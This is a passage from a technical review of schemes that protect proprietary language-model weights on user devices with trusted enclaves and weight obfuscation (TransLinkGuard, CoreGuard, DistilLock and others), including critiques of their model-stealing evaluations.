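Li and colleagues extended TEESlice to large language models in this way and report the same level of protection as full shielding. Zhang and colleagues had earlier tested the original method on BART, a smaller language model, with three text-classification tasks. The surrogate averaged 55.5% against TEESlice, 56.1% against full shielding and 81.5% with all weights exposed. On SST-2, which sorts film reviews into two labels, it scored 50.9% against both protected versions, about the same as random guessing, so that result is a weak test of the protection.

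*Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models (2025)* presents a system in which several providers contribute adapters to one public model. The adapters run in an enclave and the model runs on GPUs. With GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2-1B, the system was as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning. It answered requests 8.1 to 11.9 times as fast as the alternatives tested, an enclave without a GPU and a simpler division of work between enclave and GPU.

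Adapters do little arithmetic, but data has to enter and leave the enclave each time one runs. With an adapter in each of 32 blocks, that happens 32 times for every token the model generates. This gives owners a reason to keep fewer adapters in the enclave, if they can tell which ones a thief would need.

### Measuring which parts matter

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, choose what to hide by measurement, and their method works on a model whose training is already complete. It considers tensors, single blocks of weights that are smaller units than layers. Each tensor k gets a score:

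I = [(1/n) Σ (∂L/∂wᵢ) Δwᵢ] × [1 − cos(f_private, f_public)]

The first bracket estimates how much the latest changes to the tensor's n weights affected the training loss L, averaged per weight so that large tensors do not dominate. In the second bracket, f is a heat map of the parts of a picture that influence the decision at that point in the network. If the private model and the public base have identical maps, the cosine is 1 and the score is 0, however important the tensor is. There is no reason to hide that tensor, because a thief could get the same ability from the public model.

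The owner then hides the highest-scoring tensors and simulates a theft. Fully training a surrogate model takes about 100 passes through the data, but Sun and colleagues found that the early part of the learning curve predicts the outcome. They compare that part with the curve for a fully shielded model, which requires at most 20 passes, and adjust the selection until the thief's expected accuracy is within about one percentage point of what it would be under full shielding. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, hiding about 8% of the weights was enough, while hiding the last four layers, which contain more than 85% of the weights, was not.

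*TensorShield* also assigns each hidden tensor to either the enclave or the GPU. Small tensors run faster inside the enclave, while large ones may run faster on the GPU in obfuscated form. The table shows how long ResNet18 took to classify one picture on a HiKey960, a mobile development board.

| Dataset | Whole model in the enclave | *TensorShield* |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.30 s | 0.12 s |
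| STL-10 | 1.37 s | 0.63 s |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 3.82 s | 0.86 s |

Across all the models tested on that board, *TensorShield* was 4.3 times as fast as running the whole model in the enclave and 5.9 times as fast as GroupCover, which obfuscates every linear layer. The surrogate's accuracy was 1.03 times the black-box baseline, so the measured loss of security was small.

However, that measurement uses the same kind of attack that guided the selection. The exposed weights still contain information learned from private data, and a thief with more queries or a better training method might extract more of it than the simulated attack did. Sun and colleagues tested only image classifiers and left large language models for future work.

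*AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) selects which adapters to hide in the enclave. It adds random noise during training and uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, to rank the adapters by their effect on model theft. It prunes the most sensitive ones, which reduces their size and the data they exchange with the GPU, then puts them in the enclave and runs the rest on the GPU.

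The surrogate reached about 39% accuracy, the same as with full shielding. Answers arrived two to three times as fast as with earlier partitioning methods, and the enclave needed a quarter of the memory. However, *AegisGuard* exposes some adapters trained on private data, whereas keeping every adapter in the enclave exposes only public weights. The safety of the exposed adapters depends on the ranking being right, including for attacks that no one has tried yet.

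### When there is no public base

Keeping all the private weights in a small enclave works only when a public model provides most of the capability. A company that adapts an open Llama model to medical notes could put its adapters in the enclave and lose nothing by exposing the rest. The enclave protects the difference between the company's model and the public one, but an attacker can sometimes relearn that difference easily. In Kang and colleagues' tests with ViT-Base, a transformer image model, an attacker without the private weights reached 93.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.6% for the owner's model.

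A company that trained its own foundation model, a large general-purpose model, has no such backbone. It trained all of the model's weights itself, so all of them would belong in the enclave. It could use one of its older models as the backbone, but it would have to give that model away.

*SecureInfer (2025)* uses a version of LLaMA-2 and treats the attention projections, feed-forward blocks and adapters as sensitive, so it assigns them to an SGX enclave. These parts contain most of a transformer's weights, yet the GPU is still supposed to do the heavy matrix arithmetic. If the whole model is secret, that arithmetic involves private weights, so the owner has to disguise them before they reach the GPU.

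## How can an untrusted GPU compute with obfuscated weights?

Matrix multiplication is linear, so a GPU can do it with altered weights and the enclave can still correct the result. Suppose the model owner multiplies every weight in a matrix by a secret number, say 5. The GPU's results with that matrix are then 5 times too large, so the enclave divides them by 5. The device owner finds only the altered weights on the GPU.

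Saini and colleagues found the same cycle in several designs and call it mask, offload and restore. The enclave masks data with a secret, the GPU does the computationally heavy multiplication, and the enclave removes the mask's effect from the result. With obfuscated weights W̃, the GPU returns xW̃ and the enclave turns it into xW. Functions such as softmax are not linear, so if a softmax's inputs are 5 times too large, dividing its output can't correct the error. The enclave therefore has to remove the mask before the data reaches such a function.

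Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, set three conditions for a scheme of this kind:

- The restored result must equal xW exactly.
- The enclave's work must be negligible compared with the original multiplication.
- The obfuscated weights must not help anyone copy the model.

They define the last condition as a contest. The attacker sees several obfuscated versions of the weights and has a small labelled dataset, as in the attacks on partitioned models. The attacker wins by building a surrogate model whose accuracy is within five percentage points of the original's.

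Designers can use algebra to check whether a scheme meets the first two conditions, but it is much harder to establish that the scheme resists copying. Zhou and colleagues complain that designers have usually declared their schemes secure after showing that a few obvious attacks fail.

### Why not add a random number to every weight?

Adding a random matrix R to the weights W hides them well. For an input x, the GPU uses W + R to compute xW + xR, and the enclave subtracts xR. But R is as large as W and has no structure that would make it easier to multiply by. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, computing xR takes 16.8 million multiplications per token, exactly as many as computing xW, so using the GPU saves the enclave no work. The enclave can't compute xR in advance either, because x depends on what the user types.

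Storage is also a problem. Xiong, Sun and colleagues estimate in *LoRO* that random masks for a model with 7 billion weights could take up several gigabytes, far more than an enclave on a user's device can usually hold. They also estimate that removing such masks causes a slowdown of around a hundredfold. Practical schemes therefore use masks with some structure that the enclave can exploit, but this structure may also help an attacker.

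### Reordering the weights

Permuting weights, or changing their order, is the way to obfuscate them that takes the least computation. For example, the product of an input x = (1, 2, 3) and a column of weights w = (4, 5, 6) is 1×4 + 2×5 + 3×6 = 32. Putting both lists in the order third, first, second gives (3, 1, 2) and (6, 4, 5), and their product is still 18 + 4 + 10 = 32. Reordering only the weights gives 1×6 + 2×4 + 3×5 = 29, which is wrong.

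The same works for whole matrices. A permutation matrix π has a single 1 in each row and each column and 0 everywhere else, and xπ contains the columns of x in a new order. Its transpose πᵀ reverses the change, so ππᵀ is the identity matrix and

(xπ)(πᵀW) = xW

The owner stores πᵀW, which is W with its rows in a secret order, on the GPU. Only an input in the matching order gives the right answer. The owner can instead reorder the columns of W, in which case the input stays unchanged and the enclave puts the output back in the right order.

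To do this, the enclave only copies numbers to new positions, without any arithmetic. An attacker guessing the order of 4,096 rows would face 4,096! possibilities, a number with about 13,000 digits. However, reordering leaves the weights' values unchanged and each row intact, so the attacker may have better options than guessing.

### Four building blocks

Zhou and colleagues examined seven published schemes and found that all of them disguise their weights with some combination of four operations. Two add a mask to W and two multiply it by a simple matrix:

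- A **sparse mask** S changes only a small fraction of the weights, so the enclave has few products to compute when it removes the mask.
- A **low-rank mask** L = ABᵀ can change every weight but, like a LoRA adapter, is the product of two thin matrices, here with r columns each. The enclave never needs the full mask.
- **Column scaling** multiplies each column of W by its own secret number. The numbers form the diagonal of a matrix D.
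- A **permutation** Π puts the columns of W in a secret order.

In the table, y is what the GPU returns, x has n rows, W is a d × d matrix, and s is the number of weights a sparse mask changes. The last column is for one token with d = 4,096, a sparse mask on 1% of the weights and a low-rank mask with r = 8.

| Disguise | Weights on the GPU | How the enclave recovers xW | Enclave's multiplications or divisions | For one token |
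|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random mask | W + R | y − xR | nd² | 16.8 million |
| Sparse mask | W + S | y − xS | ns | 168,000 |
| Low-rank mask | W + ABᵀ | y − (xA)Bᵀ | 2ndr | 65,536 |
| Column scaling | WD | yD⁻¹ | nd | 4,096 |
| Permutation | WΠ | yΠ⁻¹ | none | none |

A small example shows how an enclave can remove a low-rank mask with little computation. Let x = (1, 2), and let W have the rows (1, 4) and (2, 0), so that xW = (5, 4). The secret factors are a column A = (1, 3) and a row Bᵀ = (5, 2). Their product has the rows (5, 2) and (15, 6). The GPU holds the sum of W and this product, which has the rows (6, 6) and (17, 6), and returns (40, 18). The enclave multiplies x by A to get 7, then multiplies 7 by (5, 2) to get (35, 14). Subtracting this from (40, 18) leaves (5, 4). The mask changes all four weights, but the enclave removes its effect without multiplying by a full matrix.

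An owner can apply several of these operations in a row, and the enclave then undoes them in reverse order. The enclave's costs add up, so a short sequence stays cheap. It might seem that a longer sequence would always give a more complicated disguise, but Zhou and colleagues proved that every efficient combination reduces to the same form:

W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ

For example, suppose an owner scales the columns of W by D₁, adds a low-rank mask L, reorders the columns by Π and scales them again by D₂. The GPU then holds (WD₁ + L)ΠD₂. Factoring out D₁ gives (W + L′)D₁ΠD₂, where L′ = LD₁⁻¹ is still a low-rank mask. Scaling columns after reordering them is the same as scaling them before, with the scale factors rearranged to match, so the two scalings merge into one matrix D and the result is (W + L′)DΠ.

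The general proof uses a few more rules of this kind. Applying two permutations in a row is equivalent to applying one, the sum of two sparse masks is still fairly sparse, and the sum of two low-rank masks still has fairly low rank. Repeating the four operations therefore never produces a new kind of obfuscation. An attack on the combined form threatens every scheme in the family, and a scheme outside the family needs a different operation, such as one that mixes columns.

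### Schemes that use one building block

The simplest form of scaling uses one secret number for each operation in the network. *SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) calls this number a blinding coin. The GPU can run ReLU as well as the matrix multiplications, because doubling ReLU's input doubles its output. Several scaled operations can therefore run on the GPU one after another, and the enclave removes all their coins in one step at the end.

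The coins can leak when data moves between the GPU and the enclave. Suppose the true output of a layer is 6 and its coin is 5, so the GPU returns 30. If the enclave removes the coin, applies ReLU and sends 6 back to the GPU, the device owner can divide 30 by 6 and learn the coin. SOTER prevents this by multiplying the enclave's output by a second coin. If that coin is 4, the enclave sends back 24, and the device owner learns only the ratio between the two coins. The enclave also replaces the coins periodically, using spare processor time to prepare new versions of the weights.

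Zhou and colleagues assume that the device owner records everything but lets the GPU compute correctly. Shen and colleagues also consider an owner who tampers with the GPU's results. For each offloaded operation, their enclave stores ten random inputs with the correct outputs. Because the operation is linear, the enclave can combine these inputs into new test inputs and work out the correct outputs. If inputs m₁ and m₂ have outputs F(m₁) and F(m₂), then 2m₁ + 3m₂ must give 2F(m₁) + 3F(m₂). The enclave mixes the test inputs with real data and stops if a test output is wrong. Shen and colleagues report that ten test inputs detect tampering with 99.9% probability.

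TSQP, published in 2025, also scales the weights. The GPU holds them divided by secret scale factors, and the enclave multiplies the factors back in. TSQP keeps the same factors throughout.

*NNSplitter* (2023) uses a sparse mask. It alters a small number of weights to make the model inaccurate, and the enclave holds the corrections. An altered weight far larger than its neighbours would be easy to find, so NNSplitter keeps altered weights within the original range of values. It also chooses which weights to alter by an optimisation method instead of taking those with the largest gradients, since an attacker could look for those. Magnitude, which keeps the largest 1% of the weights in the enclave, also in effect uses a sparse mask, because removing weights from the GPU's copy is the same as adding a mask that cancels them.

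LoRO uses low-rank masks. Xiong and colleagues reduce the memory further by building the masks for all layers from a few shared factors, so the enclave needs megabytes for the masks instead of gigabytes. However, the masks on different layers are then no longer independent.

ArrowCloak, from *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), combines three of the four operations. The table follows Zhou and colleagues' classification. They do not list CoreGuard, but it belongs next to TransLinkGuard based on its equations.

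| Scheme | Building blocks | Does the disguise change during use? |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Sparse mask | No |
| LoRO | Low-rank mask | Yes |
| SOTER | Scaling | Yes |
| TSQP | Scaling | No |
| TransLinkGuard | Permutation | No |
| CoreGuard | Permutation | No |
| ArrowCloak | Low-rank mask, scaling, permutation | Yes |

Changing the obfuscation is meant to stop an attacker from collecting many observations of the same secret, but it also gives the attacker several obfuscated versions of the same weights to compare.

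### TransLinkGuard, step by step

*TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) arranges permutations so that most of them cancel on the GPU without the enclave. Each transformer block has its own secret permutation π, and the owner reorders the block's weights to match it before deployment. The enclave then has to put the data into the right order for each block, a step called authorisation. *DistilLock* (Mohanty and colleagues) depends on the same step.

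The table shows how data moves through one Llama block, using the symbols from the transformer description above. The input arrives as xπ, with its columns in the secret order.

| Step | Weights on the GPU | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | πᵀW_q, πᵀW_k, πᵀW_v | Q, K, V in their true order |
| Attention output | W_oπ | uπ |
| Adding the input back | none | (x + u)π |
| Normalisation | γπ | vπ |
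| First half of the feed-forward part | πᵀW_1, πᵀW_3 | a in its true order |

In the first step, the GPU multiplies xπ by πᵀW_q. The permutations cancel, so Q is exactly what it would be in the unprotected model, and the same is true of K and V. The softmax therefore receives the correct numbers, so its non-linearity doesn't matter. The columns of W_o are in the secret order, so the attention output is too, and it lines up with xπ when the block adds the two.

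Normalisation works on a permuted row because the root mean square doesn't depend on the order of the numbers. For example, it is about 2.16 for both (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2). The learned scales γ only need to be in the same order as the columns. The feed-forward matrices W_1 and W_3 then cancel the permutation again, which gives a = SiLU(vW_1) ∘ vW_3 in its true order.

Only W_2, the last matrix in the block, requires the enclave. In Llama it has more rows than the other matrices, so Saini and colleagues give it a permutation of its own, ρ. The GPU holds ρᵀW_2 and needs its input in the order aρ. The rest of the block takes three steps:

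1. The enclave receives a, adds a secret random mask m, changes the order and returns (a + m)ρ.
2. The GPU multiplies this by ρᵀW_2. The permutations cancel and leave aW_2 + mW_2.
3. The enclave subtracts mW_2, adds the block's earlier values back and returns the result in the secret order of the next block.

The first block takes its input and the last block produces its output in the normal order, so the model behaves as before. In Li and colleagues' tests, the protected models scored within 0.02 percentage points of the originals. A thief who copies every file from the disk gets all the permuted weights but not the order that connects the blocks correctly.

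Li and colleagues also tested an attack in which a thief fine-tunes the permuted weights on 1% of the training data. The resulting surrogates were on average 1.01 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, compared with 2.50 times for an unprotected model. The thief in this test doesn't try to work out the permutations, so the result is little evidence of protection against one who does.

### What the one-time pad hides

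The mask m is a one-time pad, so the enclave uses a new one every time. Continuing the earlier example, suppose the input is (1, 2, 3), the weights are (4, 5, 6) and the pad is (7, 1, 2). The enclave adds the pad to the input to get (8, 3, 5), reorders the result as third, first, second, and returns (5, 8, 3) to the GPU. The GPU multiplies this by its reordered weights (6, 4, 5) and gets 30 + 32 + 15 = 77. The pad contributes 7×4 + 1×5 + 2×6 = 45, and subtracting that leaves 77 − 45 = 32, the result for the original input.

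The pad protects the permutation. Without it, the device owner would see (1, 2, 3) enter the enclave and (3, 1, 2) come out, and could work out the secret order. The permutation also protects the pad. If the enclave returned (8, 3, 5) in the original order, the device owner could subtract the input to get the pad, then work out how the enclave orders its final result.

Adding noise to ordinary decimal numbers doesn't hide them completely, because a very large number is still recognisable after a small random one is added. The enclave therefore converts the values to whole numbers and does its arithmetic modulo a large prime, so totals wrap around like hours on a clock. If the prime is 11, adding a random number from 0 to 10 to any value makes all 11 results equally likely, so someone who sees the result learns nothing about the original value.

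Computing mW_2 raises the same difficulty as a fully random mask because it requires multiplying by a full matrix, and W_2 contains roughly a quarter of the weights in each block. But here m doesn't depend on the user's input, so the enclave or the model owner can choose the pads and compute their effects in advance. Li and colleagues assume this precomputation when they report that the enclave does only 0.0115% of the operations for LLaMA2-7B.

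Someone still has to prepare and store the pads. For LLaMA-3 8B, one pad has 14,336 numbers and its effect has 4,096. At four bytes each, they take 74 KB per block, or 2.4 MB per token for all 32 blocks. An answer of 1,000 tokens would use 2.4 GB of prepared pads. Saini and colleagues found that these demands push practical designs towards a shortcut, in which the enclave stores a small fixed set of pads with their effects and makes "new" ones by adding them together in random proportions. The resulting pads are no longer independent, and the researchers' attack exploits this weakness.

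### How ShadowNet differs

*ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) is older than the other permutation schemes and was built for image classifiers. These classifiers' layers use kernels, small grids of weights that the network slides across a picture. ShadowNet multiplies each kernel by a secret number and adds a random kernel as a mask. The GPU also computes the mask's effect, which avoids the usual overhead of removing it.

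With w = (4, 5, 6) again, a secret factor of 2 and a random kernel f = (1, 0, 3), the disguised kernel is 2w + f = (9, 10, 15). The GPU holds the disguised kernel and f among many others, in a secret order. For the input (1, 2, 3), it returns 74 and 10, and the enclave computes (74 − 10)/2 = 32. The device owner sees every kernel on the GPU but isn't told which ones are masks or which mask belongs to which kernel.

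Each extra kernel adds work for the GPU, so ShadowNet uses the same random kernels to mask many real ones. In one example, a layer grows from 64 kernels to 76, and the 12 random kernels mask all 64 original ones. In Zhou and colleagues' terms, the masks together form a matrix of rank at most 12, so the obfuscation is close to a low-rank mask with scaling and a permutation. ShadowNet differs in that the factors of the mask are on the GPU, hidden only by the shuffling.

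ShadowNet also uses one-time pads more widely than TransLinkGuard, which exposes Q, K and V to the GPU and uses the pad only where the enclave changes the order. ShadowNet adds a new pad to the input of every offloaded layer except the first, whose input the user already knows. Because its non-linear functions stay in the enclave, the device owner never sees the true inputs and outputs of the intermediate layers. Someone with enough of a layer's true inputs and outputs could find its weights by solving simultaneous equations.

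This protection has two drawbacks. Rounding to whole numbers lowered accuracy by about one percentage point in Sun and colleagues' tests, and data has to enter and leave the enclave at every linear layer.

### Fewer crossings with CoreGuard

LLaMA3-8B has 224 linear layers, so ShadowNet would need 448 crossings for each pass through the model. *CoreGuard* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024), from a team that overlaps with TransLinkGuard's, reduced this to five. It uses the same secret permutation π for every protected block. The owner also reorders the columns of W_2, so each block's output is already in the order that the next block needs, and the enclave has to authorise the data only once.

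The table gives Li and colleagues' figures for LLaMA3-8B with a 128-token input.

| Design | Crossings | Data moved | Enclave's share of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowNet | 448 | 1,310 MB | 26% |
| TransLinkGuard | 155 | 636 MB | 0.008% |
| CoreGuard | 5 | 20.5 MB | 0.0002% |

When the model generates one token at a time, each crossing carries less data, but the number of crossings stays the same. How much time the smaller transfers save depends on the hardware.

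CoreGuard authorises the data once, halfway through the model, so that a thief who tries to replace the blocks on one side of that point has to retrain half of the model. The protected blocks after that point all use the same order, so they work together correctly, and the thief lacks only the connection between them and the unprotected blocks before them. If the authorisation came just after the first block or just before the last, the thief could keep the other 31 blocks and train a replacement for that one.

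Li and colleagues tested this with a thief who could retrain the stolen models on the entire training set for the task. Without protection, the stolen models were 9.58 times as accurate as the black-box baseline. CoreGuard's permutation reduced this to 1.17 times, almost the same as the 1.18 times they measured when the enclave hid the weights by running the protected blocks itself.

They also argue that finding π from the data entering and leaving the enclave amounts to solving Learning With Errors, which cryptographers consider hard. The argument doesn't cover a thief who ignores that data and compares the permuted weights with a public base model. Such an attack would do more damage to CoreGuard, where one recovered permutation unlocks every protected block, than to TransLinkGuard, which uses a different permutation for each block.

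*SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, proposes a newer scheme and describes the whole field in terms of this trade-off. It argues that the designs with security guarantees are slow because they involve the enclave so often, and that the fast ones are insecure.

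## How does a protected teacher train a student on the user's device?

DistilLock uses permutations like TransLinkGuard's to protect a teacher model on the customer's own machine. A hospital, for example, would receive the owner's model in obfuscated form, use it to train a small model on its case notes, and then delete the owner's model. The small model belongs to the hospital and runs without an enclave. Mohanty and colleagues presented the design at Lock-LLM, a workshop at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference.

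Their abstract describes a teacher that runs inside the enclave. In the method itself, the enclave handles only the input, and an ordinary GPU does the rest with permuted weights. The process has five steps:

1. The model owner reorders the teacher's weights with two secret permutations and sends the result to the customer.
2. The enclave masks and reorders the customer's tokens, then turns the GPU's result into embeddings that the obfuscated teacher can use.
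3. The GPU runs the teacher on these embeddings and produces correct logits.
4. The student learns from those logits, usually together with the correct answers.
5. The customer deletes the teacher and keeps the student.

### Preparing the teacher

The permutation π reorders the d numbers that represent each token inside the model. A separate permutation, π_emb, reorders the vocabulary, so the embedding table no longer shows which row belongs to which token. The owner applies both before delivery.

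| Part of the teacher | Original weights | Weights on the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | W_emb | π_embᵀW_emb |
| Queries, keys and values | W_q, W_k, W_v | πᵀW_q, πᵀW_k, πᵀW_v |
| Attention output | W_o | W_oπ |
| First half of the feed-forward part | W_1, W_3 | πᵀW_1, πᵀW_3 |
| Second half of the feed-forward part | W_2 | W_2π |
| Normalisation scales | γ | γπ |
| Output layer | W_cls | πᵀW_cls |

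Like CoreGuard, DistilLock shares one permutation between blocks, but it extends this to every block and also permutes the embedding table and the output layer.

The enclave needs little storage. Llama 3.1 8B has d = 4,096 and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the two permutations together take about half a megabyte. DistilLock leaves the embedding table on the GPU because it takes about 1 GB at two bytes per number, which is too much for many enclaves on users' devices.

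### Authorising the input

A model normally finds a token's embedding by looking up one row of the table. If the enclave asked the GPU for a single row, the device owner could see which shuffled row belonged to which token. DistilLock hides the row it needs among many others:

1. The enclave takes the one-hot tokens h, adds a one-time pad m and reorders the result, giving h′ = (h + m)π_emb.
2. The GPU multiplies h′ by the permuted table. The two permutations cancel, so it gets (h + m)W_emb.
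3. The enclave subtracts mW_emb, which someone has computed in advance, and reorders the columns. The output is x′ = hW_embπ = xπ.

The enclave presumably applies the reordering π_emb, since the paper describes h′ as leaving the enclave. The sentence just before that describes the GPU as applying π_emb, but this would reveal π_emb.

Suppose the vocabulary is "cup", "mug", "bowl" and "hammer", with these embeddings:

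| Word | Embedding |
|---|---|
| cup | (1, 2, 3) |
| mug | (1, 2, 4) |
| bowl | (2, 0, 5) |
| hammer | (7, 1, 0) |

The secret order of the stored rows is bowl, cup, hammer, mug. To get the embedding for "cup", the enclave picks "mug" and "hammer" as the pad and sends (0, 1, 1, 1) to the GPU. The GPU adds the last three stored rows and returns (9, 5, 7). The enclave subtracts the pad's effect, (8, 3, 4), to get (1, 2, 3). If π puts the columns in the order third, first, second, the enclave returns (3, 1, 2).

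Mohanty and colleagues use a sparse pad, a list of zeros and at least N/log₂N ones, because a pad that covered the whole vocabulary would make the GPU multiply by the entire table for every token. N appears to be the size of the vocabulary. For 128,000 tokens, the minimum is about 7,500 ones, so the GPU adds up about 7,500 rows.

The enclave needs a new pad for every token, even when training repeats the same text. Each pad's effect has 4,096 numbers, or 8 KB at two bytes each, so training on a million tokens would use 8 GB of prepared results.

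### Why one authorisation is enough

A block that receives xπ works as in TransLinkGuard up to the feed-forward part, whose input is vπ. The columns of W_2 are also in the secret order, as in CoreGuard, so the GPU can finish the block without the enclave:
- z′ = (SiLU(vππᵀW_1) ∘ vππᵀW_3)(W_2π) = zπ
- y′ = norm(zπ + vπ; γπ) = yπ

The input xπ has become the output yπ. The next block has weights for the same π, so it can use this output directly. After the last block, the GPU computes the logits as

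t = (y_last π)(πᵀW_cls) = y_last W_cls

The permutation disappears, and the scores come out in the normal order of the vocabulary. Data crosses between the enclave and the rest of the machine four times, however many blocks the teacher has: the tokens go in, the masked tokens come out, the GPU's result goes in, and the permuted embeddings come out. According to Mohanty and colleagues, the enclave does less than 1.2% of the operations.

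These equations normalise the data after each addition, while Llama and Qwen normalise it before each component. The design works either way. Mohanty and colleagues prove that it also works with LayerNorm, an older normalisation method that subtracts the mean as well.

Someone who copies the files and runs them without the enclave gets useless logits. In the example, the first row of the stored table is for "bowl" instead of "cup", and the table's columns are in the wrong order for the first block.

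### Training the student

The student receives the same texts without going through the enclave. The training program compares the student's logits with the teacher's, using the distillation loss given earlier. It adjusts only the student's weights, so no gradients need to pass through the obfuscated model.

The teacher also scores every position of a finished text in one pass, so one authorisation covers a whole batch of training texts. If the teacher wrote the text itself, it would need a new pass and a new authorisation for every token.

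Comparing the logits directly requires the teacher and student to have the same vocabulary. According to PyTorch, the distillation program in torchtune, the library Mohanty and colleagues used, requires both models to use the same tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. A customer therefore can't distil a proprietary teacher into whichever open model it prefers. The owner would probably have to supply a matching student, or at least publish the tokenizer.

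The final step, deletion, depends on the customer, who controls the disk and can copy the obfuscated teacher at any time. Mohanty and colleagues describe no mechanism that enforces deletion, so the design relies on the copied files being useless without the enclave.

### The lockdown experiment

Mohanty and colleagues trained students with and without authorisation, using two teacher-student pairs. In one pair, the teacher was Llama 3.1 8B and the student was Llama 3.2 1B. It is unclear which models made up the other pair, because the main text names Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-0.5B, but the appendix names Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, which are newer models of the same sizes.

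The researchers trained the students on Alpaca, a set of instructions with example answers. They tested them on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They repeated each run with three random seeds.

The students improved on their original scores when training was authorised, but when it wasn't, the teacher's logits were effectively random and the students' accuracy collapsed. The paper shows these accuracies only in a chart, so it is hard to judge how useful the authorised training was.

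An unprotected experiment by PyTorch gives some idea. It distilled instruction-tuned versions of the same two Llama models on a cleaned copy of Alpaca.

| Model | HellaSwag | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 45.2% | 55.4% |
| Student trained on the example answers alone | 46.0% | 55.3% |
| Student distilled from the original teacher | 45.8% | 55.6% |
| Student distilled only from the logits of a teacher fine-tuned on Alpaca | 46.4% | 57.2% |
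| Original teacher | 59.1% | 77.1% |

The best student gained less than two percentage points on either test and remained far below the teacher. But both tests are general, and a hospital that trains a student on its own notes might see a larger gain on its own task.

PyTorch got that best result by first fine-tuning the teacher on the training data. This would be hard with DistilLock, because the owner never sees the private data and the customer never gets the teacher's original weights. DistilLock as described is closer to PyTorch's result without fine-tuning the teacher, where the gains were 0.6 points on HellaSwag and 0.3 on CommonsenseQA.

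The failure of unauthorised training is also less informative than it looks. For the Llama pair, Mohanty and colleagues set the distillation ratio to 1.0, which, according to PyTorch, trains the student on the teacher's logits alone. A student trained only to imitate random logits is bound to get worse. An actual thief would notice that the logits were useless and train on the example answers instead, or look for a way to correct the teacher's input.

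The experiment therefore confirms that the permutations cancel for an authorised user but not for someone who ignores them. It doesn't test anyone who tries to get around the authorisation. It also ran on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU, after an SGX enclave had done the initial obfuscation and authorisation, so it provides little evidence about training on a customer's laptop.

### The surrogate experiment

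Mohanty and colleagues then tested whether the obfuscated weights would help a thief build a surrogate model. The targets were Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2-1.5B. The thief had 1,000 labelled training examples for each of eight tasks, which covered sentiment, school science questions, reading comprehension, common sense, and whether two sentences match or follow from each other.

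For each design, the thief started from any weights the design exposed and trained the model on the examples. The accuracies below are averages over the 32 results listed for each design, one for every combination of model and task.

| Design | Thief's starting weights | Average accuracy | Relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box baseline | Random | 47.3% | 1.00 |
| DistilLock | Permuted weights, as stored | 46.4% | 0.98 |
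| Serdab | True weights except the first block | 51.3% | 1.09 |
| DarkneTZ | True weights except the last block and output layer | 66.6% | 1.41 |
| ShadowNet | Weights decoded from the obfuscated ones | 74.6% | 1.58 |
| No protection | All the true weights | 80.1% | 1.69 |

DistilLock had the lowest attack accuracy of the four protected designs in 30 of the 32 cases, although Mohanty and colleagues write that it had the lowest on every task. With Qwen2.5-3B, the thief did better against DistilLock than against ShadowNet on QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. With Qwen2-1.5B, the thief did better against DistilLock than against DarkneTZ on the harder science questions. These exceptions hardly affect the average, but other features of the test make its result less reassuring.

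**The baseline is close to guessing.** Random guessing scores about 25% on HellaSwag, which has four options per question. The baseline averages 26.2% and DistilLock 24.9%. On QNLI, which has two possible answers, they average 53.6% and 54.4%. A model with billions of random weights can't learn much from 1,000 examples, and the thief who started from DistilLock's weights learned about as little. A thief can always discard the permuted weights and start from random ones, so the 0.98 doesn't mean that DistilLock is safer than black-box access.

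**A real thief would start from a public model.** With its true weights, which anyone can download, Qwen2-1.5B scored higher than Llama 3.2 3B on all eight tasks after training on 1,000 examples. It averaged 80.7%, against 75.3% for the Llama model. The baseline for that Llama model is only 49.0%. A thief who wanted to match a proprietary Llama 3.2 3B on these tasks could therefore ignore the protected files and train a public model half the size.

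A company's best proprietary model may have abilities that no public model can match, and a public starting point would then help less. Testing this would require a task on which the protected teacher clearly outperforms the public alternatives, and none of these eight tasks meets that requirement for Llama 3.2 3B.

**The thief uses a more sophisticated attack against ShadowNet than against DistilLock.** The thief first decodes ShadowNet's obfuscated weights, using an attack from earlier research, but trains on DistilLock's permuted weights without trying to undo the permutation. The gap between 1.58 and 0.98 may therefore be largely due to the difference in attacks.

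Li and colleagues tested TransLinkGuard against a thief who understood the method. The thief copied and froze the rest of the model, then trained a replacement for the part that performs the authorisation. With RoBERTa, an older language model, the resulting copy scored 78.1% on SST-2, the film-review task, compared with 75.8% for the baseline and 94.0% for the unprotected model. Mohanty and colleagues report no comparable test.

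**The thief has only 1,000 examples.** Serdab hides only the first block but scores 1.09 here, almost as low as the baseline. In Li and colleagues' tests of CoreGuard, where the thief had the full training set, Serdab scored 8.48 times the baseline, not much below an unprotected model. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the contrast suggests that 1,000 examples are too few to replace even one missing block. DistilLock might also look weaker against a thief with more data.

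That concern applies particularly to DistilLock because it authorises the data at the very start of the model, and in the CoreGuard tests theft was easier there than in the middle.

### The odds of guessing the permutation

The security argument for DistilLock is that a thief has about a 1 in d! chance of guessing π. TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard make the same argument. The number is correct, but it applies only to a thief who guesses the entire order at once and cannot check part of it.

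An attacker can use clues in permuted weights to work out their original order, without trying every possible arrangement. Zhou and colleagues do this by matching the columns of an obfuscated matrix with those of a public base model.

### The embeddings that leave the enclave

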